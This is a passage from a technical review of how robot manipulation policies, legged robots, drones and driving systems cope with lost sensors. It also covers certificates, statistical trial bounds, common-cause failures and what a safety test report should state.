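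| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| π0.5 | 16.5% | 30.7% | 34.0% | 47.6% | 3.8% | 17.6% |
| π0.5 with MINT | 15.6% | 41.7% | 49.7% | 57.1% | 11.6% | 28.6% |
| GR00T | 16.5% | 37.7% | 24.7% | 40.7% | 4.8% | 12.4% |
| GR00T with MINT | 45.7% | 65.0% | 50.4% | 59.1% | 14.7% | 36.9% |

For both ordinary policies, losing the wrist camera was worse than losing every base camera. Peri and colleagues found the opposite on their simulated arms, where the outside view was more useful. Training explains part of the difference. After training with cameras missing, GR00T solved 41.2% of the scenes without predicted images when it lost the wrist camera early, and 40.5% when it lost the base cameras early.

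The ranking of the cameras also depends on the task. Ordinary π0.5 turned on a tap in all 30 solved scenes after an early loss of the base cameras, but in none after an early loss of the wrist camera. It closed a fridge in 2 of 23 scenes without the base cameras and in 16 of 23 without the wrist camera. An average over 18 tasks hides both patterns, so engineers should test the loss of each camera on each task they care about.

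Jiang and colleagues also measured how much each part of MINT contributes to GR00T's performance. Their overall score, which averages normal performance and the nine loss conditions, was 0.246 for the original policy. Extra training on complete images, combined with predicted images at run time, raised it to 0.351. Training with missing cameras but without predicted images raised it to 0.438, and the full method reached 0.462. Predicted images therefore add little once the policy has trained with missing cameras, and each use of the world model that generates them takes about 40 times as much computation as running the policy once.

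With all cameras working, GR00T's success rate rose from 45.0% to 54.4% with MINT. The researchers suggest that training with missing cameras may reduce reliance on superficial cues, but extra training on complete images alone had already raised success to 53.2%. Masked training therefore may not have improved normal performance in this test, though it did not reduce it.

GR00T was also tested with and without MINT on a real robot, an AgiBot G2, using four table-top tasks and ten trials of each task in each condition. The version with MINT did better in every condition with cameras missing and no worse with all cameras working.

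### Losing touch

In *CoTacWAM*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested a real arm with touch sensors on both fingertips, a wrist camera and a head camera that views the whole scene. Their policy learns features that touch and wrist images share, such as whether the gripper is touching an object and roughly how hard. During training, they removed either the touch or the wrist-camera input at random and marked the missing input with a mask. They compared the policy with three others that use touch, running 20 trials for each reported result. When a sensor was missing, it was missing for the whole trial, but the head camera always worked.

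| Policy | Wipe a board, all inputs | Without touch | Without wrist camera | Move tofu, all inputs | Without touch | Without wrist camera |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FTP-1 | 45% | 30% | 0% | 45% | 35% | 0% |
| N0-VTLA | 15% | 10% | 0% | 65% | 30% | 0% |
| N0-TWAM | 55% | 30% | 0% | 30% | 25% | 0% |
| CoTacWAM | 80% | 60% | 70% | 85% | 55% | 75% |

The three other policies never succeeded without the wrist camera. Jin and colleagues trained CoTacWAM with some inputs missing but gave the other three no extra training for missing inputs, so the table mostly compares training with and without sensor dropout. CoTacWAM succeeded at both tasks without the wrist camera, so the tasks are possible without one.

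Across the two tasks, CoTacWAM succeeded in 33 of 40 trials with all inputs, 29 without the wrist camera and 23 without touch. The difference between 33 and 29 could easily be chance, but the drop to 23 probably reflects a real loss of information. The network's predictions of whether the gripper was touching something were correct 92% of the time from wrist images alone and 99.9% of the time with touch. A guess based only on how common contact is would be right 81% of the time.

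Losing touch sensing could also disable part of the robot's error recovery. CoTacWAM has a separate detector that uses touch and joint readings to recognise a failed attempt and start another. These retries raised success from 50% to 80% on inserting a plug and from 80% to 100% on wiping. The missing-sensor tests did not use retries, so losing touch sensing may harm the complete system more than those tests showed.

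Other policies would lose little without touch because they barely use it. In *ContactBench 1.0* (2026), adding touch to two vision-only policies did not meaningfully improve their success, speed or contact forces. In some failures the sensor did not cover the place where contact occurred, and in others it detected the contact but the policy did not search for a better position. Similarly, in *TacO* (2026), policies with touch slid a plug along the socket and got stuck, because the demonstrations contained no recoveries. CoTacWAM's training does include recoveries, such as withdrawing a blocked plug.

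### Before and after contact

Only the cameras can locate an object that the arm has not touched yet. Once the gripper holds the object, touch and joint sensors provide some of the information that is lost without cameras. *On the Importance of Tactile Sensing for Imitation Learning* (2025) compared policies on a robot that strikes matches, with 30 trials each. Policies with vision but no touch often pressed too hard, too lightly or not at all, while policies with touch but no vision more often made contact in the wrong place. Policies with both senses did significantly better than either. *TacO* likewise found that its policies used vision and joint positions mainly for grasping and rough alignment, and that touch was critical for the last part of an insertion.

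The kitchen tests of Jiang and colleagues suggest that the timing of a camera loss can matter a lot. When GR00T with MINT lost all its cameras while opening a drawer, it succeeded in 8% of 36 scenes if the loss came 30% of the way through the task, 31% at 45% and 78% at 60%. Later losses probably did less harm because the gripper often already had hold of the handle, and pulling requires no view. When it had to move an object from the counter to the stove, it succeeded in none of 40 scenes, whenever the loss came, because even with the object in its grip the robot still had to find where to put it down.

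Training with missing cameras also matters after the robot makes contact. When all cameras failed 60% of the way through an attempt, GR00T without this training opened the drawer in only 18% of the scenes it had solved with working cameras.

A loss at 60% also leaves less of the task to do, so these figures do not isolate the effect of contact. A cleaner test starts the fault at a physical event, as Suh and colleagues did when they began some of their blackouts and frozen images after the gripper had closed. A sensor-loss specification for an arm should treat reaching, holding and placing as separate cases, because a robot that passes in one can fail completely in another.

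Touch can also help a robot stay upright. *TACT* (2025) describes a humanoid that handles boxes with its arms and upper body. In 252 trials, the robot fell three times with a policy that used both touch and vision, ten times with one that lacked touch, and never with one that lacked vision. The last two policies never had the missing sensor, so the falls do not show what a sudden loss of touch would do.

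### Legged robots that cannot see the ground

For a walking robot, the important difference is between ground it can feel with its feet and ground it has to see in advance. *CAP* (2026) tested this on a Unitree G1 humanoid with its forward-facing depth camera clear, partly covered or fully covered. Each entry is the number of successes in five trials.

| Depth camera | Stairs | Platform | Gap | Mixed course |
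| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Partly covered | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Fully covered | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot climbed stairs with its camera covered because it could detect each step from its joint readings and balance after contact. It cannot detect a gap this way until its foot is already over it, so no training method could make up for the covered camera unless the robot had seen or mapped the gap earlier. CAP stores information from earlier images, but its training never included a complete loss of depth data on platforms or gaps. It also has no way to stop safely when it cannot see, although stopping before the gap would be better for this robot than attempting it. The researchers list a safe stop as future work.

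Partial damage caused much less trouble. CAP trains one network to reconstruct a clean depth image from a damaged one and another to estimate the body's motion from recent joint and balance readings. The policy always receives both outputs. In simulation with heavily damaged depth images, CAP completed 97.9% of trials over four kinds of terrain. A system that switches to a blind policy when the images look bad completed 80.6% on stairs and none on platforms, gaps or hurdles, because it discarded images that still contained useful information. That system had trained with milder sensor noise, so the comparison probably exaggerates the disadvantage of switching.

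Switching to a controller that doesn't use vision works well where vision is optional. *RENet* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives a four-legged Unitree GO1 two networks that estimate its motion and surroundings, one with depth images and one without. A third network reconstructs each depth image. A large reconstruction error counts as a fault, and the robot switches to the network that doesn't use depth images. It can switch back when the images improve. *VB-Com* (2025) takes a related approach on a humanoid, handing control to a separate blind policy when poor perception disrupts its walking.

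In a simulated test of RENet, 20 robots walked on flat ground while receiving noisy depth images. With the vision-based estimator alone, they wobbled under mild noise and fell under strong noise. When RENet could switch away from that estimator, they kept walking steadily. Walking on flat ground does not require vision, so the corrupted input caused the falls.

To avoid switching back and forth, RENet smooths its decision:

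new trust = 0.9 × old trust + 0.1 × (1 if the image looks normal, 0 if not)

The system uses the blind estimator when trust falls below 0.5. Zhang and colleagues report a switching delay of less than 0.04 seconds, but the formula seems to imply a longer one. Full trust falls below 0.5 only after seven bad images in a row, because 0.9⁷ is about 0.48. The network processes ten images a second, so this takes 0.7 seconds unless the smoothing runs much more often than the images arrive.

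The fault detector also raised false alarms close to stair edges. The real camera, unlike the simulated one, cannot measure distances below about 10 cm, so the detector classified normal images as faulty. The resulting brief switches did not destabilize the robot. In an outdoor test of about a kilometre, it walked through dense grass, climbed stairs and a 48 cm platform, and crossed gaps without human intervention.

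A second terrain sensor can help, but how much depends on the terrain. *Agile perceptive multi-skill locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2026) compared lidar alone, a depth camera alone and both together at speeds of 1 to 7 m/s. Lidar alone did fairly well on low stairs, rough ground, gaps and high steps, while the depth camera alone did particularly well on hurdles and stepping stones. The combination did best throughout.

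### Drones that lose a camera

If one camera on a multi-camera drone fails, the drone can often turn to point another towards where it needs to go. Rehberg and Alexis (2026), in *Sensor-Layout-Agnostic Navigation via Geometric Observation Canonicalization*, trained a policy that uses this ability. Their software combines all depth camera measurements into one spherical image centred on the drone, in which each cell contains the distance to the nearest obstacle. A mask of the same size marks which directions the cameras cover. If a camera fails, its part of the mask becomes zero, and the policy's input keeps the same form.

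Training used one to four cameras in random positions and directions. The tests took place in simulated rooms with 37 obstacles, and the drone had to come within 1 m of its goal. The last two columns show the results when one camera failed during the flight.

| Cameras at start | Share of directions covered | Reached goal | Collided | Reached goal, one camera lost | Collided, one camera lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
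| 1 | 12% | 78% | 13% | – | – |
| 2 | 22% | 87% | 9% | 74% | 15% |
| 3 | 31% | 91% | 6% | 85% | 10% |
| 4 | 38% | 94% | 4% | 92% | 5% |
| 5 | 46% | 95% | 3% | – | – |
| 6 | 50% | 94% | 4% | – | – |
| 7 | 55% | 94% | 3% | – | – |

Adding cameras helped up to about four or five, and it also made the failure of one camera less serious. Losing one of two cameras lowered the success rate by 13 percentage points, while losing one of four lowered it by two.

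Drones that started with four cameras and lost one mid-flight did about as well as drones that always had three. Drones that lost one of two cameras did slightly worse than drones that always had one (74% against 78%), even though they had the second camera for part of the flight. The sudden change may itself cause some harm, but most of the drop in performance comes from the smaller field of view.

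After the loss of one of two cameras, 11% of drone flights neither reached the goal nor collided, but ran out of time. Running out of time is much less serious than a collision, so test results should count the two separately, just as they should separate a car's safe stops from its crashes.

Training rewards the drone for moving in directions its cameras cover. When a real drone started with its only active camera facing away from the goal, it turned on the spot until the camera faced the goal, then flew forward. In another flight, the researchers switched from the active camera to one facing the opposite way. The drone stopped, turned about 180 degrees and continued. It also kept flying when one of three cameras failed. These flights were demonstrations and were not repeated enough times to calculate a success rate.

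The mask raised the success rate only when the network was also trained to reconstruct the spherical image and the mask from its own features. The full system, with both the mask and this extra training task, averaged 88% success with one to four cameras, compared with 76% when both were removed. Adding the mask alone lowered the average to 66%, though the drone collided slightly less often.

In simulation, the policy also performed no worse when the software's value for a camera's horizontal direction was wrong by up to about 9 degrees, so a camera that has been knocked slightly out of line need not be treated as lost.

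These tests were easier than some real failures would be, for two reasons. The mask flagged every loss immediately, but a frozen depth image would still have counted as a clear view. The real drone also estimated its own motion with radar and inertial sensors, which kept working when a camera failed. A drone that relies on its cameras for motion estimates too could lose those estimates, and would then have trouble even stopping to turn.

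## Deciding what safety claim the tests and certificates support

Each of these tests covers a limited number of trials, but a safety claim also has to cover situations that nobody has tried. Engineers can support such a claim with a certificate or a statistical bound. A *certificate* is a mathematical proof that a system stays within stated limits for every input or fault in a stated set. A *statistical bound* is an upper limit on the system's failure rate, calculated from repeated trials. Either one can be correct and still leave out the sensor losses that will occur in use.

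### Certificates for small input changes

Most certificates for neural networks cover small changes to the input. A common method, *randomised smoothing*, runs the network on many noisy copies of an input and combines the outputs, for example by taking their median. If a change to the input is small compared with the noise, the noisy copies look much the same with or without it, so the combined output can't change much.

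Blanking a camera image is a much larger change than smoothing can usefully certify. A colour image of 64 by 87 pixels consists of 16,704 numbers, here between 0 and 1. The size of a change is usually measured by squaring the change in each number, adding the squares and taking the square root. If a typical value is 0.5, blanking the image is therefore a change of 0.5 × √16,704, or about 65. With noise of standard deviation 0.25 and 1,000 noisy copies, smoothing can certify changes of up to about 0.7. Noise strong enough to certify a change of 65 would hide the image's contents.

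*CLARGA* (2025) gives a bound for a modality that goes missing altogether:

change in output ≤ K × L × β × size of the missing input

Here β is the modality's weight in the fusion step, and L and K limit how strongly the encoder and the output layers can amplify a change. With β = 0.5 and K = L = 1, the bound on how much the output could change after losing the image above is 32, which is too large to be useful for a steering command between −1 and 1. The proof also assumes fixed attention weights, although a missing input would normally change them.

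Other certificates cover a whole episode. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) distinguishes proofs that a single action stays the same from proofs that the total reward stays above some minimum. The second kind is closer to what a safety claim needs. But both that paper's method and *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) set one small budget for all the input changes in an episode. A camera that stays blank for 100 steps would use √100 × 65 = 650. A policy can meet a minimum average reward and still fail disastrously in rare episodes. Li and colleagues address this by certifying a measure that gives more weight to bad episodes.

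### What COMMIT certifies

*COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends smoothing to detectors that combine a camera with lidar. It certifies detection of one vehicle ahead while the vehicle turns by up to 30° either way, or while its distance varies between 10 and 15 m. These changes alter the image greatly, so the method divides the range into small steps, such as 0.1°, tests 1,000 noisy copies at each step and bounds the detector's output between steps.

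The method gives two guarantees, each with 95% confidence. The first is that the detector reports the vehicle with a confidence score of at least 0.8. The second is that the volume shared by the detector's box and the true box is at least half their combined volume. The table gives the share of 62 simulated scenes in which each guarantee held over the full range of rotation.

| Detector | Sensors | Vehicle reported | Box in the right place |
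| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MonoCon | Camera | 75.8% | 0% |
| SECOND | Lidar | 0% | 0% |
| CLOCs | Both | 50.0% | 53.2% |
| FocalsConv | Both | 100% | 0% |

Using both sensors helped, but no detector did well on both measures. CLOCs had a weaker guarantee of reporting the vehicle than the camera-only detector did. When the distance varied, FocalsConv had no certified scenes over the full range.

Both sensors work throughout, so the certificate does not cover sensor loss. It applies to one frame and one vehicle, and does not cover pedestrians or false detections. It also leaves out how the car responds, so a car could have a certified detection in every frame and still brake too late.

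### How many loss patterns there are

At a single recorded moment, complete sensor losses are easier to check than small changes in sensor readings because there are few of them. With three sensors, seven masks leave at least one working, and a tester can run the network with each.

Each step of a run can have a different mask, so a run of T steps has up to 7^T possible mask sequences. That is about 282 million for 10 steps and more than 10⁸⁴ for 100. Nobody can test them all, and most would never happen because they have sensors failing and recovering at nearly every step.

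A loss specification can make the number of dropout sequences small enough to test them all. Suppose it allows one of three sensors to fail once, for at most 20 consecutive steps of a 100-step run. That gives 5,430 sequences, counting only outages that fit within the run. At ten seconds per simulated run, testing them all takes about 15 hours. Allowing a second outage of the same kind raises the number to 13.7 million, which would take more than four years at the same speed.

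Even the 15 hours of testing cover only one starting situation. The car's position, the traffic and the wind can vary continuously, so testing every mask sequence from that start still covers only a sample of what can happen.

Another way to limit the sequences is to allow at most m missed updates in any K consecutive steps. The tool *SAW* (2020) analyses whether a system with missed deadlines stays safe under such a limit. A limit of two in ten suits a data link that drops occasional packets, but it excludes every outage longer than two steps, so a proof based on it would not apply to a crashed lidar driver.

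### How a small error grows

Suppose frame-by-frame checks show that losing a sensor changes the action only slightly, enough to put the car at most 0.02 m off within one step. To see what this means for a whole run, compare two cars that start in the same place, one with all its sensors and one without. If e is the distance between them, then

next e ≤ g × e + 0.02

The growth factor g describes what would happen to an existing gap if both cars had all their sensors. It is below one if the controller corrects deviations and above one if they grow. The 0.02 is the new error from the missing sensor. Applying the rule T times, starting from e = 0, gives

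e ≤ 0.02 × (1 + g + g² + … + g^(T−1)) = 0.02 × (g^T − 1) / (g − 1)

| Growth factor | Largest gap after 10 steps | Largest gap after 100 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.13 m | just under 0.2 m |
| 1.0 | 0.20 m | 2 m |
| 1.05 | 0.25 m | 52 m |

The same error per step is harmless in one system and leaves the other without any useful guarantee. After ten steps the three cases still look alike, so a short test would not tell them apart. (The 52 m is a limit and not a forecast. Real errors often cancel, but the proof cannot rely on that.)

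The calculation also needs the 0.02 m error bound to hold wherever the car goes, and the recorded frames may not include those places. The bound fails for the two-sensor car with weights of 1.5 and −0.5. With both sensors, the car halves its offset at every step, so g is 0.5 and the gap should never exceed 0.04 m. Without the camera, its error per step is 0.75 times its offset, which stays below 0.02 m only within 0.027 m of the lane centre. The permitted gap of 0.04 m is outside that range, so the proof fails, and the car does leave its lane. Engineers therefore have to check that the error bound holds everywhere within the gap it allows.

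*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that in some tasks the error of a simple learned policy grows exponentially with the length of the run, even though the machine and the expert are both stable. If the machine may be unstable, no method that learns only from recorded demonstrations can rule out such growth. A policy that learns to copy a full-sensor policy while missing one of the sensors faces the same difficulty. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies two remedies: committing to several actions at a time, and collecting demonstrations that explore more than the expert's usual path.

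### When the safe action is a different one

A proof that losing a sensor hardly changes the controller's action may not show that the controller is safe, because a car that loses its lidar in fog should slow down even if it would otherwise have held its speed. If the test requires acceleration to stay within 0.5 m/s² of the full-sensor value, a car that brakes at 3 m/s² would fail and one that holds its speed would pass.

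The requirement should therefore concern the outcome, such as staying in the lane and being able to stop before an obstacle. The test score has to agree with that requirement, and the driving score may not. In one test in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, two parked cars blocked the road. A driving model that hit them in all 12 runs had an average driving score of 52.2, while three others that stopped every time averaged 37.8 to 40.6. The paper proposes *decision accuracy* instead. Each case is labelled in advance as passable or blocked, and the score averages the share of passable cases that the car gets through without contact and the share of blocked cases in which it stops. A car that always stops therefore scores only 0.5. Testers could label each entry in a loss specification in the same way, as a loss to drive through or one to stop for.

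Doing nothing is not always safe either. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, had a robot hold a pan of wax on a hotplate, where it had to lift the pan before the wax passed 72 °C. A learned safety filter estimated how much margin the robot could still keep after each action, and took over when the margin became too small. (This is a learned form of *reachability analysis*, which works out the states from which a machine can still avoid failure.)

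With a colour camera and a heat camera, the filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. A filter trained and run on colour images alone left it on the hotplate in 17 of 20. A third filter also ran on colour images alone, but its network had learned to reconstruct the heat images during training. Training with the extra sensor apparently taught it to lift the pan, which it did in every trial. It did so at more variable temperatures, because it still couldn't determine how hot the wax was.

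A second experiment shows that a robot with a safety guarantee can still refuse a lot of harmless work, especially when it lacks a useful sensor. The robot had to avoid spilling rice from an opaque bottle that might be full or empty. Kim and colleagues used 50 recorded spills to set the filter's threshold so that it would let through at most about 12% of spills. With a full bottle, the robot spilled in 7 of 50 trials both with and without a touch sensor, which is consistent with the target. With an empty bottle, where pouring was harmless, the filter allowed pouring 60% of the time with touch but only 18% without it.

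### Proofs for controllers that lose measurements

Control theorists have proofs that cover whole runs with missing data. *Finite horizon constrained control and bounded-error estimation* (Rutledge, Yong and Ozay, 2020) starts from a finite list of allowed loss patterns, much like a loss specification. In its cruise-control example, a car estimates its own speed, its distance from the car ahead and that car's speed. At most one of the four middle measurements in a window of six may go missing, so the list has five patterns. If every estimation error is at most 1 (in metres or metres per second) at the start of the window, every error stays at or below 1.15 during the window and is at most 1 again at the end.

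An estimator designed as if all four middle measurements were missing could guarantee only 2.99. The better estimator adapts to what has happened so far, so once a measurement has gone missing, it can rely on the rest arriving. An overly cautious specification can therefore weaken a guarantee enough to make it useless. In another simulation, where drones followed a leader through a narrow passage, the worst-case design could not rule out a collision with the wall, but the adaptive one could.

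Silent faults are harder, because the controller doesn't know which sensor to ignore. Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Fault Tolerant Neural Control Barrier Functions for Robotic Systems under Sensor Faults*, handle them with a *barrier function*. This is a function of the machine's state that is positive inside a safe region. The controller only picks actions that keep it from falling below zero, so a machine that starts inside the region stays there. The method needs a list of possible faults, each affecting a known group of sensors, and the faulty readings may take any value. It works as follows:

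1. For each fault on the list, estimate the state without the sensors that this fault would affect.
2. Look for an action that is safe according to all of these estimates.
3. If there is none, compare the estimates that disagree with one that leaves out both groups of sensors, and discard whichever is far from it.

If its conditions hold, the method keeps the machine safe with at least a chosen probability, whichever fault on the list occurs. One demanding condition is that the remaining sensors must still be able to track the state after removing those affected by any two of the faults. A car that must stay safe despite the silent failure of its camera, lidar or radar therefore has to be able to track everything relevant with any one of them alone. A car with only two sensors could not meet the condition if either might fail. The researchers tested the method on a mobile robot avoiding obstacles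 and on a spacecraft rendezvous.

Other barrier methods allow for random losses. Akbarzadeh, Mamduhi and Lavaei (2025), in *Safety Controller Synthesis for Stochastic Networked Systems under Communication Constraints*, consider a controller whose measurements arrive late and sometimes not at all, and whose commands can also get lost. When a measurement is missing, the controller predicts the state from its model. The certificate puts an upper bound on the probability of entering an unsafe region within a fixed number of steps. Their test system was an electrical circuit.

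A follow-up, *Safe Packetized Control for Stochastic Constrained Networked Systems* by Akbarzadeh, Ashoori and colleagues (2026), covers a wider class of systems. It handles late measurements and lost commands, but not lost measurements. The controller sends several future commands at once, and the machine works through them until the next packet arrives. The number of stored commands depends on how likely a long run of losses is. Both papers assume that losses are independent. Under that assumption, a machine with five stored commands and a 10% loss rate has at most about a 1% chance of running out within 1,000 steps. If the same share of losses comes in outages that last ten steps on average, the machine will almost certainly run out in that time.

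All four proofs require equations for how the machine moves and how its sensor readings depend on its state. None covers a large network that steers from camera images.

*Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (Moayedikia, 2026) offers a guarantee that does apply to such networks, but it covers only their predictions. The network outputs a set of possible answers, such as "car or van", and for every combination of working sensors, the set contains the right answer with a chosen probability. The method does this by calibrating a separate threshold for each combination on examples with known answers.

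A guarantee of 90% per prediction is weak for a controller that makes ten predictions a second. If nothing is known about how the errors are related, each prediction needs a 99.9% guarantee to ensure at least a 90% chance that all 100 predictions made in ten seconds are right. That takes at least 999 calibration examples per mask, for a total of about 7,000 with three sensors and 4.1 million with twelve. The examples must also resemble the data the network receives in use, and a machine that acts differently without a sensor may create situations that are missing from the calibration data.

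### How many trials a claim needs

Where no proof is available, the safety claim rests on trials. A policy that fails with probability p completes n independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For 30 trials and a failure rate of 9.5%, that probability is 5%, so 30 trials without a failure only put an upper limit of 9.5% on the failure rate at 95% confidence. This limit is approximately 3/n.

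*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses the exact version of this calculation, which also works when some trials fail. The upper limit is the failure rate at which the observed number of failures, or fewer, would occur only 5% of the time. With no failures in 30 trials, the more familiar normal approximation gives an interval from 0 to 0, which wrongly implies that the policy can never fail.

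| Failure rate to rule out, at 95% confidence | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

Few of the robot experiments come close to the second row. For example, Cassie's 24 runs with failed joint sensors are still consistent with a true fall rate of nearly 12%.

The limits apply to each entry of the loss specification separately. Thirty trials for each of ten losses make 300 in total, but a loss that causes a failure 9% of the time still has a 6% chance of showing none in its 30 trials. More entries also mean more chances for a limit to be wrong. To rule out a failure rate of 1% for 20 entries with 95% confidence in all 20 limits at once, a tester needs 597 trials without a failure per entry, instead of the 299 needed for a single limit.

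Trials must also be independent and resemble real use. Thirty attempts to lift the same cup from the same spot are closer to one trial than to thirty. GS and colleagues reset the simulator before each episode and draw a new starting state and new noise. The limit then holds for that simulator and range of starting states, but it may not hold on a real road.

Repeated attempts also weaken the test. A policy that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing the 299-trial test. If a team tests 14 such versions, each on new trials, the chance that at least one passes is 51%. The final version therefore needs a fresh set of trials, with their number fixed in advance.

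The result also depends on what counts as a failure. GS and colleagues count an episode as failed if the policy misses its goal or breaks a safety limit, so a policy cannot look safe by ending every episode early. For sensor losses, the goal has to include a safe stop wherever the specification calls for one.

Injecting faults saves a great deal of testing. If a car loses its lidar once in 1,000 hours and crashes after at most 1% of such losses, lidar losses cause at most one crash in 100,000 hours. The 1% comes from fault-injection trials, but the rate of losses has to come from vehicles in use, and an error in that rate affects the final figure just as much.

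### When sensors fail together

Multiplying two sensors' failure rates gives the rate at which both fail together only if the failures are independent. Suppose a camera and a lidar are each down 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down 1% × 1% = 0.01% of the time. Now suppose a tenth of each sensor's outages have a common cause, such as a shared power supply, that disables both. The common cause alone disables both sensors 0.1 × 1% = 0.1% of the time. Independent failures add 0.9% × 0.9%, or about 0.008%, for a total of roughly 0.11%, about eleven times the first estimate.

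Adding a third sensor on the same power supply would not solve the problem, because all three would still be out 0.1% of the time. That is a thousand times as often as three independent failures would coincide (0.0001%). Giving one of the sensors a separate supply would help far more than adding another sensor to the old one.

Bench tests of components can easily miss common causes of failure because they examine each sensor alone. Logs from complete vehicles can reveal these causes, but only with enough data. In 10,000 independent samples of a vehicle's operation, we would expect one double failure if the causes were separate and about 11 if a tenth were shared. In 1,000 samples, we would expect 0.1 and 1.1, so the log may well contain none in either case.

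### What a test report should state

A reader can judge a safety claim only if the report gives the conditions under which it holds. It should include:

- the version of the policy and of the software around it, including what replaces a missing input
- each loss tested, with its onset, duration and severity, and how soon the policy was notified
- the range of speeds, weather and starting positions, and how the testers drew cases from it
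- the number of trials for each loss, with crashes, safe stops and unfinished tasks counted separately, and an upper limit for the failure rate
- results for the same policy with all sensors, and for a policy that never had the missing one
- the assumptions behind any certificate, such as the largest input change, the equations of motion or the independence of losses
- the components that sensors share, and the evidence for how often they fail together
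- the entries of the loss specification that nobody tested.

A claim based on such a report might read like this. In simulated motorway driving at up to 25 m/s on dry roads, the car lost one of its three sensors once per run, for up to two seconds, and the policy received notice within 0.2 seconds. In 299 independent runs for each sensor, the car never left its lane unintentionally or hit anything, and in 12 runs it stopped safely on the hard shoulder. For each sensor, the probability of an unintended lane departure or collision in these conditions is below 1%, with 95% confidence. The tests did not include frozen data, fog or the loss of two sensors at once.
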